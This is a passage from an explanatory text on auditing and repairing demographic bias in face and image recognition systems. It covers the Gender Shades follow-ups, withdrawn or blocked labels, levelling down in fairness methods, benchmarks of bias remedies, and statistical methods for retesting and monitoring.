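All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results in the first audit, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The change log in Microsoft's *What's new in Azure Face* lists a significant improvement to the gender classifier in May 2018, three months after the researchers publicly named the company.

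This makes it likely that publicity played a part, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos doesn't prove it. An estimate of the effect would need two numbers:

effect of publicity = improvement at named companies − improvement at unnamed companies

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their improvement since then can't be measured. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The researchers had also sent the named companies their results privately in December 2017, and that warning alone may have prompted some of the work.

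A later test gives stronger evidence, because by then Amazon had been through an audit too. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested three companies' gender classifiers in October 2019 on photos of 80 celebrities. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. In 2018, Amazon's classifier had misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men, so it had apparently improved a great deal after the repeat audit named it. But the two tests used different photos, and much-photographed celebrities may be easier to classify.

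The same test showed how narrow such repairs can be. Microsoft's and Amazon's software also estimated people's ages, a task the earlier audits had left out. For both companies, the share of estimates within eight years of the correct age was about 29 percentage points higher for the best-served group than for the worst-served group. This suggests that companies mainly fix the problems auditors publish. The size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only 20 people, and age is harder to judge than gender for everyone.

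Microsoft and IBM both stressed the importance of training data, but neither published enough detail for outsiders to tell which change had worked. Collecting more data can also cause new harm. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photos whose licences allowed reuse, but the people in the photos had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

### Withdrawn outputs

Microsoft later withdrew the gender classifier it had repaired from general use. On 21 June 2022 it stopped offering new customers seven outputs of its face software: emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and make-up. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft said that experts don't agree on what "emotions" are, and that nobody has a way to infer them from expressions that holds across regions and groups of people. It also feared that customers could use such labels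 to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. It kept the outputs for some accessibility tools, such as its Seeing AI app.

The withdrawal is now less complete than the announcement suggested. Microsoft's current documentation page, *Face detection, attributes, and input data*, lists only emotion and gender as retired. The other five attributes are "limited", and customers with a responsible use for them can email the team. The change log still lists all seven as retired.

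After Google Photos tagged two Black people "gorillas" in 2015, Google removed the label as an emergency measure and promised longer-term work, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that one of the lasting fixes was to remove gorillas and some other primates from the app's vocabulary.

The block was still in place in 2023, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Two former employees blamed the original mistake on a shortage of Black people in the training photos. Apple's photo app also avoided labelling primates, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of the same tests, *Apparent Failure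 to Accurately Label Primates in Image Recognition Software*.

Google has since rebuilt the search in Photos around its Gemini models, so the 2023 tests don't show whether it still blocks the ape labels. Google said it would add a switch back to the classic search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). It still blocks other words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) found in August that neither kind of search returned results for "cannabis".

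As with CLIP's list of permitted answers, removing a label doesn't change what the model has learned. If the model's highest-scoring label for a Black person is blocked, the app may show the next one, which could also be an animal. In 2021, Wired reported that image-labelling software on an iPhone had labelled cartoons of dark-skinned people "animal". In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a writer describes how Apple's app confused his late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana, with his wife's dog. These cases show that avoiding the word "gorilla" doesn't prevent the insult, but they don't show how often such mistakes happen or that a blocked label caused them.

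Blocking the "gorilla" label also hides the fault from outside auditors, who would find no people wrongly labelled that way. An internal team can turn off the block in a private test and count how often the model applies the label to a person. If the count stays high after retraining, the retraining hasn't fixed the fault.

The two withdrawals address different problems. Google's model gave a useful label to the wrong pictures, so better training could in principle make the block unnecessary. In gender classification, the label itself can be the problem. Raji and colleagues argue that the task promotes stereotypes and excludes transgender and non-binary people even when the classifier gives the expected answer. Withdrawing the feature meets that objection, but making it more accurate wouldn't.

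### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the better-served group gets worse service, which philosophers call levelling down. If a face login fails for 2 percent of light-skinned users and 6 percent of dark-skinned users, engineers could tighten the threshold for light-skinned users until the login fails for 6 percent of them too. This would close the gap without helping any dark-skinned user.

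Software that searches for a "fair" model can equalize results by lowering performance for the groups the model serves best, which few engineers would do deliberately. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces the problem to the way developers choose models. They require equality without specifying how to reach it, then take the most accurate model that meets the requirement.

A simple example shows why that model tends to level down. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of the smiles in group A and 70 percent in group B, and each group already has its most accurate threshold. Accuracy is nearly flat around its peak, so a small move away from the best threshold costs almost nothing and a large one costs a lot. If the cost grows with the square of the move and the groups are the same size, the cheapest way to close the gap minimises

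*a*² + *b*², where *a* + *b* = 20

Here *a* is how far group A falls and *b* is how far group B rises, in percentage points. Both are 10, so both groups end at 80 percent. Half of the reduction in the gap comes from the detector missing more smiles in group A than before.

In large neural networks, both groups can lose. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain that such a network can learn its training images almost perfectly. It then makes hardly any errors on them for either group, so a rule that demands equal errors on those images has nothing left to correct. The gap appears on new images, and is roughly

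gap ≈ |*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ|

where *V* is the extra error in each group on images the network hasn't seen. A rule that looks only at the training images can't measure this, but it can still disrupt the training and make the model worse for everyone. Some fairness measures even improve when that happens. A detector that answers "smiling" to every picture finds all the smiles in both groups, so it has no gap in the smiles it misses.

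The researchers tried a range of existing remedies on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photos, with women and men as the groups. Averaged over 13 attributes, the remedies lowered accuracy for both groups, although most improved the usual fairness scores.

Their own remedy generates extra training faces by blending similar ones. With 10,000 training images, it raised accuracy for the worse-served group from 85.7 to 85.9 percent, but the gap between the two groups in how often the model detected an attribute that was present widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A team that looked only at this gap would have rejected a model that was slightly more accurate for both groups. The remedy had a larger effect when the researchers used 160,000 images and split each gender by whether the attribute was present. It raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.7 to 68.1 percent but lowered overall accuracy from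 87.4 to 85.8 percent.

A larger and more recent test reached a similarly sobering result. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 remedies with an ordinary model whose settings they had tuned carefully. They used seven image datasets, six of which show people or their skin. One remedy couldn't run on one dataset, which leaves 90 combinations. Adding up their counts for the final test images gives:

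| Effect compared with the ordinary model | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both groups did better | 29 |
| Only the worse-served group did better | 9 |
| Only the better-served group did better | 13 |
| Both groups did worse | 39 |

Many of the differences are small, so some of these results are due to random variation. Even so, a team that applied a remedy from the research literature without checking it would have had less than a one in three chance of helping both groups.

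The most dependable remedy was RandAugment, which randomly changes the training pictures, for example by rotating them or altering their colours. Its inventors didn't design it to reduce bias, but it improved results for both groups on all seven datasets. Tan and colleagues recommend trying such changes before any specialised method. In their averages, however, the accuracy gap widened on five of the seven datasets because the better-served group gained more. Whether RandAugment succeeded therefore depends on whether the team wanted a smaller gap or better service for the people with the worst results.

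For errors, it is usually better to aim for a low error rate in the worst-served group. Zietlow and colleagues advise teams to release a model if that rate is low enough, and otherwise to collect more images of that group. This advice doesn't apply to a cropping model that must choose between two people, because showing one group more often means showing the other less.

Using a larger model doesn't reliably fix unequal treatment. Tan and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Average accuracy rose with size, but the average gap grew from 3.9 points in the smallest version to 7.3 in the largest.

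### The retest

Teams need to retest a fix on images they did not use to design it. Tan and colleagues chose each remedy's settings on one set of images and then checked the remedy on another. One remedy, DFR, helped both groups on all seven datasets when checked on the images used to choose its settings, but on only two when checked on the other images.

When a team tests several versions of a fix and keeps the one that scores best, that score tends to overstate how well the fix works. If ten versions are equally good and the test measures each with a standard error of 1 point, the top scorer will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. A team therefore needs one labelled set for comparing versions and another that it uses only for the final check.

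In the final check, the team should run the old and new models on the same images and count only the images on which they differ. If the new model corrects *c* old failures and adds *d* new ones among *n* images of different people, then

improvement = (*c* − *d*)/*n*

margin = 1.96 × √(*c* + *d* − (*c* − *d*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose a new face detector finds 40 faces that the old one missed in 1,000 photos of older women, but misses 15 that the old one found. The detection rate improves by 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The 15 new failures are worth examining separately, because they may have something in common, such as headscarves.

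The team has to repeat the test for every subgroup, including those that had no problem before. It also has to test inputs the fix shouldn't affect, such as the prompts about history that Google overlooked when it tuned Gemini. Other products that use the same model need retesting too.

As in the original audit, the team sets its limits beforehand and compares the whole confidence interval with them. For a release, it might require that the new model's failure rate is no more than 3 percent in any subgroup and has not risen by more than half a percentage point in any of them.

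The team should also set its rules for counting errors before the test, because a company that can choose them afterwards can usually find a set that its product passes. After *Gender Shades*, IBM reported that its new classifier misclassified 3.46 percent of darker-skinned women on a similar set of portraits. The repeat audit put the figure at 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. The auditors had counted answers at any confidence level, but left out photos in which the software found no face.

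### After launch

A staged launch limits the damage if the retest missed something. Twitter showed full photos to a small group for about two months before showing them to everyone. During such a trial, a team can compare complaints, refusals and errors between people with and without the new version.

Once everyone has the new version, the team can label a fresh sample from each group every month, having decided in advance how many failures will trigger an investigation. Suppose the accepted failure rate is 2 percent and the team labels 500 images per group, so it expects about 10 failures in each. If the threshold is 18 failures, a group whose true rate is still 2 percent will reach it by chance in a little over 1 percent of months. If the true rate doubles to 4 percent, the group has about a 70 percent chance of reaching the threshold in the first month. With eight groups, the team should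 expect a false alarm in roughly one month out of ten, so it needs a second sample before it withdraws the new version.

Companies that sell a model can't see all the conditions in which customers use it. Microsoft gives its face-matching customers software for measuring gaps on their own photos. It also advises them to have people review the results, to help anyone who believes a result is wrong, and to watch for changes in accuracy as conditions vary. A customer who moves an entrance camera to a darker hallway could create a gap that the original test did not find.
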